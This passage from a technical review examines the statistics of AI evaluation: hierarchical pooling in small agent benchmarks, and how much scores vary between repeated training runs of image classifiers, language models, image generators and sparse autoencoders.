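The share of variation attributed to items depends on the scale of the analysis. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits several mixed-effects models to the same results on SciCode, a scientific coding test. Items account for 23.5% of the variation in a model of the 0-or-1 scores and 76.6% in a model of the log-odds. Random variation in single answers is a large part of the total on the 0-to-1 scale, whereas the log-odds describe the underlying chance of success. An analyst who wants the standard error of an accuracy score needs the share on the 0-to-1 scale. The log-odds figure is better for describing how much difficulty varies, but it would greatly understate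 the benefit of collecting repeated answers to each item.

### HiBayES and pooling in small evaluations

Many agent evaluations have only a few results for each kind of task. A single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, according to *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's announcement of a method for such data. The results are also nested, with answers grouped by item, items by subdomain (such as Python programming), and subdomains by domain (such as coding).

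*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) analyses all these levels together with a Bayesian mixed-effects model. The model relies mainly on *partial pooling*, which estimates each group's success rate from its own results and those of similar groups. The less data a group has, the more its estimate moves towards the common average.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks in one small category, with a standard error of 15 points. Other categories average 80%, and true rates differ between categories with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best weight for the category's own result is

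10² / (10² + 15²) = 0.31,

so the pooled estimate is 0.31 × 60% + 0.69 × 80%, or about 74%. Its standard error is 8.3 points instead of 15. Getting the same precision without pooling would take more than three times as many tasks.

Pooling assumes that the category is one of a family and that nothing marks it out in advance as unusual. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the expected squared error for one particular group as

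w²v + (1 − w)²d²,

where w is the weight on the group's own result, v is the variance of that result, and d is the distance between the group's true rate and the common average. In the example, pooling makes the estimate worse if the category's true rate is more than about 21 points from the average. If it is 30 points below, the typical error rises from 15 points to 21. This is a serious drawback in a safety test whose purpose is to find the one category where a model behaves unusually badly.

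The amount of pooling also depends on the prior. In their comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior under which benchmarks in the same domain typically differ by about 0.1 or less in log-odds, which is 2.5 percentage points near 50% accuracy. They had between 257 and 3,498 items per benchmark, enough data to outweigh the prior. With ten items per benchmark and only a few benchmarks, the same prior would make the estimates almost equal.

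Luettgau and colleagues' examples with large data sets show little benefit from pooling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items, with a Bayesian 95% interval of 44% to 49%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives almost the same range, 44% to 50%. They warn that conventional error bars are narrower and could mislead, but the bars in their comparison show only one standard error. In the comparison with GPT-4o, pooling and ordinary t-tests led to similar conclusions.

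The method is more useful on GAIA, a test of AI assistants with 165 tasks, which Luettgau and colleagues ran about ten times per task and setting. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every one. A *beta-binomial* model, which draws a separate chance of success for each task from a Beta distribution, predicted the results better than an ordinary binomial model. They also used the beta-binomial model to estimate how the effect of reasoning effort varied with task difficulty. More effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

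The true values in these examples are unknown, so the examples don't show whether the intervals have the right coverage. The best evidence that they do comes from simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, in which a similar Bayesian model of clusters had the right coverage on short tests where the usual formulas failed.

HiBayES is less sound when it compares two models by whether their intervals overlap. If the intervals don't overlap, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the models differ, which is a stricter test than necessary. If one interval lies inside the other, they conclude that the models perform equally well, which can be badly wrong with little data. Two models that each solve 5 of 10 tasks have identical intervals, yet with a uniform prior the difference between their true rates could be almost 40 percentage points in either direction. An analyst can avoid both problems without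 more data by computing an interval for the difference itself. The software already draws thousands of plausible success rates for each model, so the analyst can get this interval by subtracting one model's rates from the other's.

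## Repeated training of classifiers

To measure training noise, researchers train the same classifier hundreds or thousands of times and change only the random choices. For standard image classifiers, scores on a fixed test set vary by a few tenths of a percentage point between runs, while accuracy over the whole distribution the test set was drawn from barely changes. When training is less stable, some runs produce better models than others by chance, so a single run is weak evidence about the method.

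### Which random choices matter

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues published influential measurements on five tasks: classifying photographs, outlining objects in photographs, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system. On each task, they varied one source of randomness 200 times while holding the others fixed. The sources included the network's initial weights, the order of the training examples and the choice of data. To vary the data, they sampled a new training set with replacement from the available examples and tested the network on the examples left out.

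The choice of data produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples. Repeating the search for good hyperparameters 20 times with each of three search methods produced scores that varied, on average, about as much as those from different initial weights.

Drawing a new sample of the data changes both the training examples and the test items, and the test items seem to account for most of the resulting variation in scores. On the three classification tasks, the scores varied about as much as the binomial formula predicts from the number of test items alone.

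Bouthillier and colleagues compared this noise with published progress and found that the average improvement over the previous best result was about twice the standard deviation of a single score. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of one score, so with one run per method, an improvement of this size has z = 1.41 and a p-value of 0.16. This calculation somewhat understates the evidence for the published improvements, because methods tested on the same items share some of the item noise.

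### One search, many runs

Repeating the whole procedure 100 times, including the hyperparameter search, took 1,070 hours of computing. Searching once and then training 100 times took 21 hours, about 51 times less. Because the runs in this faster method share one search, their average score can never be more precise than the average of about 1/ρ independent repetitions, where ρ is the correlation between the scores of runs sharing a search.

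Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much the cheaper runs were worth on their five tasks:

| What varies between the 100 runs | Equivalent number of full repetitions |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | at most 2 |
| Data only | 2 to 10 |
| Everything except the search | 2 to 100 |

Varying more sources of randomness takes no extra computation, because each run needs new random choices anyway. Training 100 networks and changing only the initial weights, which was common practice at the time, is little more useful than two full repetitions. On the least favourable task, even varying everything else was no more useful than two full repetitions.

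### How often decision rules err

Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated comparisons with the variances they had measured. They counted one method as meaningfully better than another if it would win at least 75% of the time when a researcher trained and tested both afresh. Three rules for declaring a winner had very different error rates:

| Rule | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, gap above two standard deviations | about 10% | about 75% |
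| Average of 50 runs each, same threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, from 50 pairs of runs | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging 50 runs did so badly because the threshold was fixed at two standard deviations, which matches the average published improvement. If scores vary normally, a method that wins 75% of the time leads by only about one standard deviation, so it will nearly always be rejected, however many runs the researcher adds. The problem is the fixed threshold rather than the averaging, since a t-test on the same averages uses a threshold that shrinks as runs are added.

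To compare methods A and B under the recommended rule, the researcher trains both on several random splits of the data and records the share of splits on which A wins. A percentile bootstrap gives an interval for that share. Method A counts as better if the whole interval lies above 50% and its upper end exceeds 75%. Distinguishing a true share of 75% from 50% with 80% power takes about 29 pairs of runs, far more than the three or five that many researchers have the resources for.

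The probability of outperforming also depends on the length of the test. Suppose A's true lead is one point and each method's score has an independent standard deviation of 1.5 points, nearly all of it item noise. A then wins 68% of the time, below the 75% threshold. On a test four times as long, the standard deviation halves and A wins 83% of the time, although neither method has changed. An interval for the gap in accuracy avoids this problem because a longer test narrows the interval without changing the quantity being estimated.

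### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

A developer might train a network many times with different seeds and keep the one that scores highest. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Picard notes that computer vision researchers widely regard a 1.8-point difference as significant. But a range this wide is expected by chance, because 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with this standard deviation typically span about 1.8 points.

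Longer training left the standard deviation at 0.20 points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the scores of 50 runs from the same pretrained weights still spanned about 0.4 points. Because the spread of scores stayed the same once training had converged, Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. But the same spread would appear if every seed gave an equally good network and some scored higher by chance on the particular test images.

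In a study published in 2023 and revised in 2024, Jordan ran one CIFAR-10 training recipe 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the training data, accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

Jordan then divided the test images into two halves. If lucky seeds produced better networks, the networks that did well on one half would also do well on the other. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half was not even above average on the second. Rerunning this recipe and keeping the highest score would therefore raise the reported score without producing a better network. When networks were trained for only four passes through the data, their scores on the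 two halves did agree, so the differences between these briefly trained networks were real.

### Separating real differences from luck with the items

Equally good networks get different scores because they make different mistakes. Jordan found that, across runs, a mistake on one image was almost independent of a mistake on another. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. Of about 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the rate expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

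Write εᵢ for the share of runs that get item i wrong. If mistakes are independent, the test score has a variance of Σεᵢ(1 − εᵢ)/n² between runs. A network that is really better has a lower chance of error on many items together, and such shared changes add further variance. Jordan's estimator of the variance in distribution-wise accuracy is this excess, with a small correction:

n/(n − 1) × [Var(test score) − Σεᵢ(1 − εᵢ)/n²].

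If mistakes on different test examples were independent, test accuracy after 64 passes through the training data would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points between runs. The observed value was 0.149. The standard deviation of distribution-wise accuracy was therefore only about 0.03 points (√(0.149² − 0.145²)), which accounts for a twentieth of the variance in test accuracy. After four passes, the predicted standard deviation was 0.22 points and the observed value was 0.56, so distribution-wise accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.52 points.

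Confirming that a real spread is tiny takes a very large number of runs, because the estimator subtracts two nearly equal quantities. With ten runs, the observed variance would typically be off by almost half, whereas Jordan was looking for an excess of 5%. But a few runs are enough to reveal a spread that is mostly real.

### Predicting the spread from one run

For yes-or-no tasks, Jordan derived a formula that predicts the spread between runs without retraining. It relies on class-wise calibration, which means, for example, that among images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% really are cats. Other researchers had already found that neural networks approximately have this property.

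Suppose a share q of runs answers "yes" to an item. By calibration, the right answer is "yes" with probability q. A run is then wrong with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

The result on that item varies between runs with a variance of q(1 − q), exactly half the error rate. If all runs have nearly the same distribution-wise accuracy, averaging over n items gives

Var(test score) ≈ err/2n,

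where err is the method's average error rate. Jordan tested the formula on 511 tasks, one for each way of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and its predictions almost exactly matched the observed spread. The usual binomial formula gives err(1 − err)/n, about twice as much when errors are rare, because it also includes the variation from drawing new items.

If A were a yes-or-no classifier with an error rate of 16% on 500 items, the formula would give a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Retraining A would typically move its score by that much even if every run produced an equally good model. With more than two classes, the same argument gives only a lower bound on the variance, which is the error rate divided by the product of the number of items and the number of classes.

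### When runs really differ

This pattern does not hold when training is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large and BERT-Base 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. Distribution-wise accuracy varied between runs by 2.08 points for BERT-Large and 0.21 points for BERT-Base. Training BERT-Large several times and keeping the run with the best validation score is therefore worthwhile. For BERT-Base, the top 15% of runs on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

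The difference matters to anyone who has trained each method only once. The last column below shows how often two runs of the same method would differ significantly in a paired test at the 5% level. These rates are calculated from the two measured spreads, assuming scores are roughly normally distributed.

| Training | Spread of test scores, in points | Spread of distribution-wise accuracy | False alarms |
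|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.03 | 6% |
| ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.03 | 6% |
| BERT-Base on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 44% |
| BERT-Large on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 | 47% |

When training is stable, a paired test between two trained models is almost valid as a comparison of their methods, provided that the claim covers only the training data and hyperparameters used. The test is close to useless for BERT-Large, whose training is unstable. Wang suggests checking this directly by running the paired test on pairs of models that differ only in their training seed and counting the significant results. In Wang's experiments, the count was higher than chance predicts on one question-answering test and lower on HellaSwag.

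Training runs that perform equally well on familiar data can still differ on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated a real spread between runs of 0.03 points on photographs of the same kind. On three test sets with deliberately different images, such as sketches, the spread was 0.18 to 0.26 points, for reasons Jordan did not identify. A developer whose users will submit unusual images therefore has more reason to train several times than results on the ordinary test set would suggest.

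Some image classifiers also show a real spread between runs on their ordinary test sets. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three kinds of network on three sets of photographs, 50 times each. The ConvNeXt-Tiny networks averaged 67.8% on the 10,000 test images of Tiny-ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.69 points between runs. Independent mistakes can produce at most the binomial formula's 0.47 points, so distribution-wise accuracy must have varied by roughly half a point or more. Huang left out two common stabilising techniques to preserve the variation between runs, so accuracy might vary less with a more typical training recipe.

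Adding training data can make repeated runs differ more. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a number together with its uncertainty, repeating the training 50 times at each of nine training-set sizes. On several real datasets, the spread between runs peaked at an intermediate size. In the worst case they highlight, with 100 training examples of bicycle rentals in Seoul, a single run came within 10% of the average error only 5.9% of the time. A different training objective largely removed the peaks, and similar experiments with classifiers showed no such peaks.

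### How the two main studies fit together

Bouthillier and colleagues treat variation between runs as a serious threat to comparisons, while Jordan finds that standard runs are all about equally good. These results are compatible because Bouthillier and colleagues measured test scores, which depend partly on luck with the particular test items, and Jordan estimated the variation between runs that remains after removing that luck.

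Jordan's results also agree with those of Bouthillier and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the variance of Jordan's scores between runs was about 40% of the variance given by the binomial formula. Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the data gave roughly the binomial variance, and that changing the initial weights usually gave less than half of that. These results are about what one would expect if most of the networks were equally good but made different mistakes.

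Jordan's experiments suggest why the various sources of randomness had such similar effects. After 64 passes, changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, and changing the weights, data order and image alterations together gave 0.160. After long training, a network with a single initial weight multiplied by 1.001 disagreed with the original on 5.14% of the test images, while two networks trained with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. If any small change produces a network with its own set of mistakes, there is little point in dividing the variance among the sources.

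A 2021 result fits this account less well. On some tasks, varying all sources of randomness gave a better estimate of average performance than varying the data alone, although new data should already have produced a fresh set of mistakes. Jordan's finding may not extend to those tasks, since it held on CIFAR-10 only after long training. In shorter runs, varying any one source produced less variance than varying all of them together.

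One run per method is not enough for a comparison, even when the real spread between runs is small. With two methods as stable as Jordan's, the gap between single runs on the same 10,000 images would vary by 0.21 points from seeds alone. Detecting a true gain of 0.2 points on those images with 80% power would take nine runs of each method. Jordan also kept the training data and hyperparameters fixed, so the 0.03-point spread leaves out chance variation from the choice of either, and Bethard's objection to comparisons that vary only the seed still applies.

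### Comparisons with only a few runs

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a cautious test for researchers who can run each method only three times. They train both methods with the same three seeds, compute the gap between the methods' scores for each seed, and compare the average gap with the averages produced by randomly flipping the gaps' signs. Three gaps have only eight sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below about 0.25. No difference in Du's experiments was significant under this test, including a one-point gain in news classification for which an unpaired t-test gave p = 0.003.

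A test that can never reach significance cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones, although Du presents this caution as a safeguard. Du expects the test to start detecting moderate gains with five seeds, but the lowest possible p-value with five is 0.06, so a researcher needs at least six. Du's check for false alarms was also uninformative, because it trained the same method twice with the same seeds and every gap was exactly zero.

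Jordan's experiment with a single altered weight suggests that sharing seeds between methods seldom cancels noise after long training, even though it is meant to work like sharing test items. Two different methods diverge at least as much as two networks that began almost identical, so there is no particular reason to expect a seed that is lucky for one method to be lucky for the other.

Showing that two methods perform equally well also takes more than a few runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) re-examined a comparison of two ways to train a network that detects unfamiliar images. With two runs per method, the average AUC scores differed by no more than 0.006. Given the spread between those runs, an experiment of that size had only about a 3% chance of showing that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01.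 Twelve runs per method would raise the chance to 80% if the methods were exactly equal.

### Certified robustness varies far more than accuracy

Accuracy can be stable across training runs while certified robustness varies. A network is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that no change to the image below a set size would alter how the network classifies it. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and stopped each at about 99.4% accuracy. They then tried to certify 100 images per network, allowing up to five minutes for each proof.

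Accuracy varied by 0.06 points between seeds. The share of certified images averaged 54% at one perturbation size, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that classified photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost, the highest standard deviation was 11.8 points. The largest improvement in 11 earlier papers on certified robustness was 9.85 points, and none of those papers gave confidence intervals.

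On MNIST, seeds that did well on one half of the test images also did well on the other half, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between the numbers of images certified in each. Consistent with this, chance variation with 100 images would account for only about five points of the 28.9-point spread. On the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.31 for some perturbation sizes, but with only ten networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

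Le and Cao advise against choosing the seed with the best certified robustness, because the advantage may not last on new images. Their MNIST results nevertheless support that choice for a developer who needs one robust network, provided that a separate set of images confirms it. The warning is sound for claims about a training method, and a single run would provide almost no evidence for such claims at this level of variation. It is less clear how far the warning applies to the 11 papers, because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, and results from methods designed to produce certifiable networks may vary less.

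### Training logs as a source of precision

Since training runs are expensive, Huang tested whether the logs that each run leaves behind could narrow the interval for a comparison. If runs with a low validation loss early on tend to finish with high accuracy, part of the variation in final scores is predictable, and an analyst can subtract it:

adjusted score = score − θ × (early loss − average early loss),

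where θ is the slope that relates final accuracy to early loss. With a correlation of r between the two, the variance falls by a share of about r², minus roughly 1/k for estimating the slope from k runs. The analyst has to fit the slope separately for each method. Two methods may have different early losses precisely because one is better, and a common adjustment could remove part of the difference under study. In Huang's procedure, the reported gap stays the same and only its interval changes.

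Huang chose to adjust for the validation loss measured a third of the way through training, before looking at which statistics worked best. With 50 runs per method, the adjustment narrowed eight of nine intervals by 1.9% to 8.8%, as much as 4% to 20% more runs would have. With ten runs per method, it widened all nine. The narrower intervals changed no conclusions, because the networks differed by 1 to 12 points and the original margins of error were all below 0.25 points.

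Searching the logs for a better predictor and adjusting for it increased the variance in six of nine cases, by up to 41%. Each run offered hundreds of candidate statistics, and the one most correlated with accuracy in 40 runs often had little relation to accuracy in the ten runs that Huang had held out. The adjustment reduced the variance for all three ConvNeXt-Tiny networks, by up to 34%, but an analyst would not know beforehand which case applies. Early logs therefore offer a small gain without extra training to an analyst who already has dozens of runs and fixes the statistic in advance, but they don't help an analyst who has only three runs.

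## Repeated training of language models and image generators

Developers usually train a frontier language model only once at full size, because another run would cost about as much as the first. They can't measure its training noise directly, so they have to infer it from something cheaper:

| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs of a smaller model | The spread between complete runs | Any change in that spread with size |
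| Neighbouring checkpoints of the one large run | How much scores move late in training | Where a different run would have ended |
| Several fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model | The spread that fine-tuning adds | The spread from pretraining |

### Ten pretraining runs

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict general text. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, using 210 billion tokens each time. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They saved 21 checkpoints per run, tested them on 13 benchmarks, and published the typical standard deviation between runs as a reference for other developers.

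They found that this seed spread was generally well below the 95% margin from the test items. But that compares one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. Dividing the published margins by 1.96 puts both on the same scale:

| Benchmark | Average final score | Seed spread, in points | Item standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
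| HumanEval | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| TriviaQA | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Natural Questions | 16.4% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, choosing the answer text | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |

If all ten models were equally good and made independent mistakes, the seed spread could exceed the item standard error only by chance. The excess on TriviaQA and Natural Questions is small enough to be due to chance. It is larger on BIG-Bench Hard and the letter version of MMLU, which suggests that changing the seed altered many answers together.

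On the version of MMLU in which models answer with a letter, the models scored about 25%, no better than guessing among four options. A model that guesses may favour one letter, and if a model trained with another seed favours a different letter, thousands of answers change. This would explain why scores varied less than half as much between seeds when the same models chose between the texts of the answers. Madaan and colleagues recommend the text version for experiments early in training.

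The spread in scores across seeds gives a rough threshold for comparing two sets of training data with one run each. For models like these, seeds alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than about 2.2 points on ARC-Challenge or 0.6 on HellaSwag. These thresholds apply only to the benchmarks' own questions and don't account for the effect of data order.

Wang compared pairs of models that differ only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, more pairs differed significantly than chance predicts, so some seeds produced better models there than others. On HellaSwag, fewer did than chance predicts, which can happen by luck in a small set of runs because pairs that share a model are not independent. Both results fit the table, where the seed spread is relatively large on Natural Questions and small on HellaSwag.

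A few runs with item-by-item records are enough to estimate answer noise precisely, but estimating training noise takes more runs. A training seed changes many answers together, and these joint changes show up only in the total scores, of which each run gives one. With ten runs, an estimate of the standard deviation of the total scores is typically off by about a quarter.

### Neighbouring checkpoints

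In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer with only one large training run can use its checkpoints in place of repeated runs. They trained 20 language models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. For each benchmark, they compared the spread in scores between runs with the spread among the last checkpoints of a run, both as a share of the average score.

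Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from initial weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. Heineman and colleagues therefore use checkpoint noise as their general measure of training noise, because training large models repeatedly is too expensive.

This correlation shows that benchmarks with noisier scores across checkpoints tend to have noisier scores across seeds too, but the two kinds of noise can still differ in size. If the seed spread were always three times the checkpoint spread, the correlation would be perfect, but an error bar based on checkpoints would be only a third as wide as it should be. Some correlation is expected anyway, because a short test or a low average score increases both measures.

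A rough comparison suggests that checkpoint noise can be smaller than seed noise. In the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter run, accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged over 1.7 points. If those scores were independent and roughly normal, their standard deviation was about 0.4 points, half the spread across seeds that Madaan and colleagues found with larger models. Neighbouring checkpoints also share their initial weights and nearly all of their training, so bad luck in the run would lower all their scores.

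Checkpoints are more useful for choosing benchmarks and steadying their scores. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, has little item noise, but its scores jump between checkpoints, and a confidence interval over items would not show this. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints reduces these jumps. Heineman and colleagues used existing models trained on 25 data sets to check how often a pair of small models ranked two data sets in the same order as a pair of large ones. For the average of 30 benchmarks, checkpoint averaging raised the agreement from 68.9% to 71.3%. On single benchmarks, most changes were about a percentage point or less, and some were negative.

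Scores based on probabilities vary less than right-or-wrong scores. When Madaan and colleagues scored ARC-Challenge by the probability of the answer instead of by accuracy, the ratio of the average score to its seed spread rose from 46 to 382. That ratio would also be high for a score that is nearly the same for every model, so a higher ratio doesn't show that the new score is better for comparing models. Heineman and colleagues divide the range of scores across different models by the checkpoint noise. A probability-based score also did better by this measure on most benchmarks, and on ARC-Challenge the ratio rose from 6.6 to 44.8.

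### Several hundred image generators

The most detailed retraining study of 2026 concerns image generators. Researchers usually rank these by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with real ones, using features that an image classifier extracts from both. A lower FID is better. Many papers report a single FID from one trained network.

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same generator with 25 different seeds and scored each network on ten separate sets of 50,000 generated images. The average FID was 34.74, and the 250 scores ranged from 33.59 (best) to 35.69 (worst). The standard deviation was 0.137 when only the images were redrawn from one network and 0.438 when the network was retrained, 3.2 times as large.

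Generating more images therefore does little to make a comparison of training methods more precise. With one network and one set of images, the total standard deviation is about 0.46. Ten sets of images from the same network lower it only to 0.44, because the variation between networks remains. Averaging over ten networks would lower it to about 0.14.

Dufour and colleagues then varied one source of randomness at a time. At every training step, their method mixes fresh random noise into the example images, which gives a third source besides initial weights and data order:

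| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of FID between runs |
|---|---|
| All three sources | 0.438 |
| Noise added during training | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| Only rounding errors | 0.047 |

If the three sources acted independently, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.50, which is 14% above the observed 0.438. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the sources overlap. But with 20 to 25 runs, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 15%, so the apparent overlap could be due to chance, as could the ranking of the top two sources. Data order was unusual in that most runs scored almost the same and a few were clearly worse.

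The last row of the table is a control. Dufour and colleagues trained 24 networks with identical seeds, so the runs differed only in how several processors rounded their sums. The final weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, but FID barely changed. For these generators, repeating a seed on the same equipment nearly reproduces its score, so a seed that scored well by chance will score well again. By contrast, changing a single weight in Jordan's image classifiers by a tenth of a percent altered as many answers as a new seed did.

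### Does the spread shrink with size?

A small model is a good substitute for a large one only if the two have similar training noise. Dufour and colleagues trained generators of four sizes, with about 20 to 25 seeds each, for up to 2 million steps. The average FID roughly halved as training continued, and the spread shrank too. The standard deviation stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the average at every size and checkpoint, with a median of 1.3%.

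At the end of training, the relative noise was 0.74% for the smallest network, 1.24% and 1.72% for the middle sizes, and 1.42% for the largest. A developer who measured only the smallest network would have underestimated the relative noise of the largest by about half. That estimate is still useful as a rough guide, but the largest generator tested is not a frontier model, and the study covers one architecture, one training objective and one collection of images.

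Their paper gives several thresholds for dismissing a difference in FID, from 1.3% to about 4%. The higher end is right when each method is trained only once. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.41 × 1.3%, or 1.8%, so it must exceed about 3.6% to be significant. The FIDs of two equally good methods would differ by more than 1.3% about half the time.

A lucky seed can also make training look faster. Among the largest networks, the one with the best seed reached the worst seed's final FID in half as many steps. For the two smaller sizes, it took a fifth fewer steps. If a paper compares single runs and reports training 1.3 times as fast, the speedup may therefore come only from a good seed. Early results don't reliably identify the good seeds. After 200,000 steps, the correlation between the seeds' current ranking and their final one was only 0.39 to 0.61.

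Generators also have a guidance setting, which controls how closely an image follows the requested category. Tuning it for each network and set of images roughly halved the relative spread, from 1.26% to 0.67%, and improved the average FID to 7.4. It also changed which seeds scored best, with eight of the 25 moving at least five places in the ranking. A network chosen for its untuned score may therefore no longer be the best after tuning.

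### Fine-tuning runs that collapse

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, specialised dataset. It takes far less compute than pretraining, so developers can repeat it even with large models. Some of the largest differences in results between random seeds come from this stage.

*Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes language models on corrected versions of their own failed answers. Three training seeds of this method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. On the paper's larger tests, retesting one fixed model typically changed its score by only about 0.6 points. An error bar from those reruns would be accurate for that model but would leave out nearly all the variation between training seeds. The 95% interval for the method's average over seeds is 58% plus or minus 59 points, which covers every possible score.

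The method looks more unstable on some tests than on others. On other mathematics problems that Deshmukh and colleagues held out of training, two versions of the method had standard errors of only 0.6 and 1.5 points over three seeds with the model Qwen3-8B. They average most of their results over three training seeds, but some tables give error bars from repeated answers by a single trained model. They warn that claims about the method have to be judged against the spread between training seeds.

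Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and built several new training sets to improve accuracy. They later repeated one configuration of a Qwen model with three seeds and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 items. This 7.7-point range was wider than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions.

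They describe training noise as roughly twice the item error of ±3.4 points. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the item standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds, 4.4 points, is about two and a half times as large. That standard deviation is estimated from only three runs, so its 95% interval is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Their estimate that 11 runs per recipe would be enough to detect a 6.3-point effect is equally uncertain, since the same calculation gives 3 runs if the standard deviation is 2.3 points and about 400 if it is 27.7.

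The low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. All three models still reasoned in Greek, with typical reasoning lengths of 132 to 152 words. Accuracy therefore varied more across the three runs than language or reasoning length did. Some of the language result is less informative because the models were already at the maximum.

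High training noise also makes it hard to show that a change has no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that selecting training examples by quality "does nothing", because a model trained on selected examples scored 69.5% and one trained on random examples scored 69.0%. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points per run, the margin of error for this 0.5-point difference is about 12 points, so selection could help or harm substantially. The only recipe effect they still defend, a difference of 6.9 points, comes from comparing groups among 15 separately trained models.

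### When every seed picks a different winner

Training noise also affects research tools. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a language model's internal signals into parts that people may be able to interpret. Researchers compare new versions on a standard set of scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four similar versions with three seeds each and recorded which version ranked first on each of 34 scores.

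Only nine of the 34 scores gave the same winner with all three seeds. Sixteen gave two different winners and nine gave three. If the winners were random, about two scores would give the same winner with every seed and about 13 would give three different winners, so the scores contain some information. But several of the nine consistent scores measure closely related things, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the original signal. Another of the nine gets worse as the autoencoder trains, so consistency across seeds doesn't make a score valid.

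Chanin also split the variance of each score between the version, the training seed and the checkpoint. The version accounted for more than a fifth of the variance in only seven scores. The results also show why checkpoint noise is an unreliable measure of seed noise:

| Score | Share from version | Share from seed | Share from checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
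| Interpretability test with one feature | 5% | 71% | 24% |

The variation between checkpoints would greatly overstate the variation between seeds in reconstruction error, partly because it includes steady improvement during training. It would understate the variation between seeds in the interpretability test. Repeating that test on a fixed autoencoder changed the score by only about 1%, but each training seed produced a different winner.

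The scores agreed with one another more when the autoencoders had very different designs. Those runs were five times as long, so Chanin trained each design only once, and the rankings might not hold with new seeds.

### Papers that report negligible seed variance

Some papers report that seeds hardly matter because they varied the seed used in evaluation rather than in training. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) tests models on video and images, mostly from fixed cameras. It reports standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.42 points on five tasks across three runs of one trained model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with different seeds. The weights were the same in every run and the model always output its most probable next word, so changing the seed could have almost no effect.

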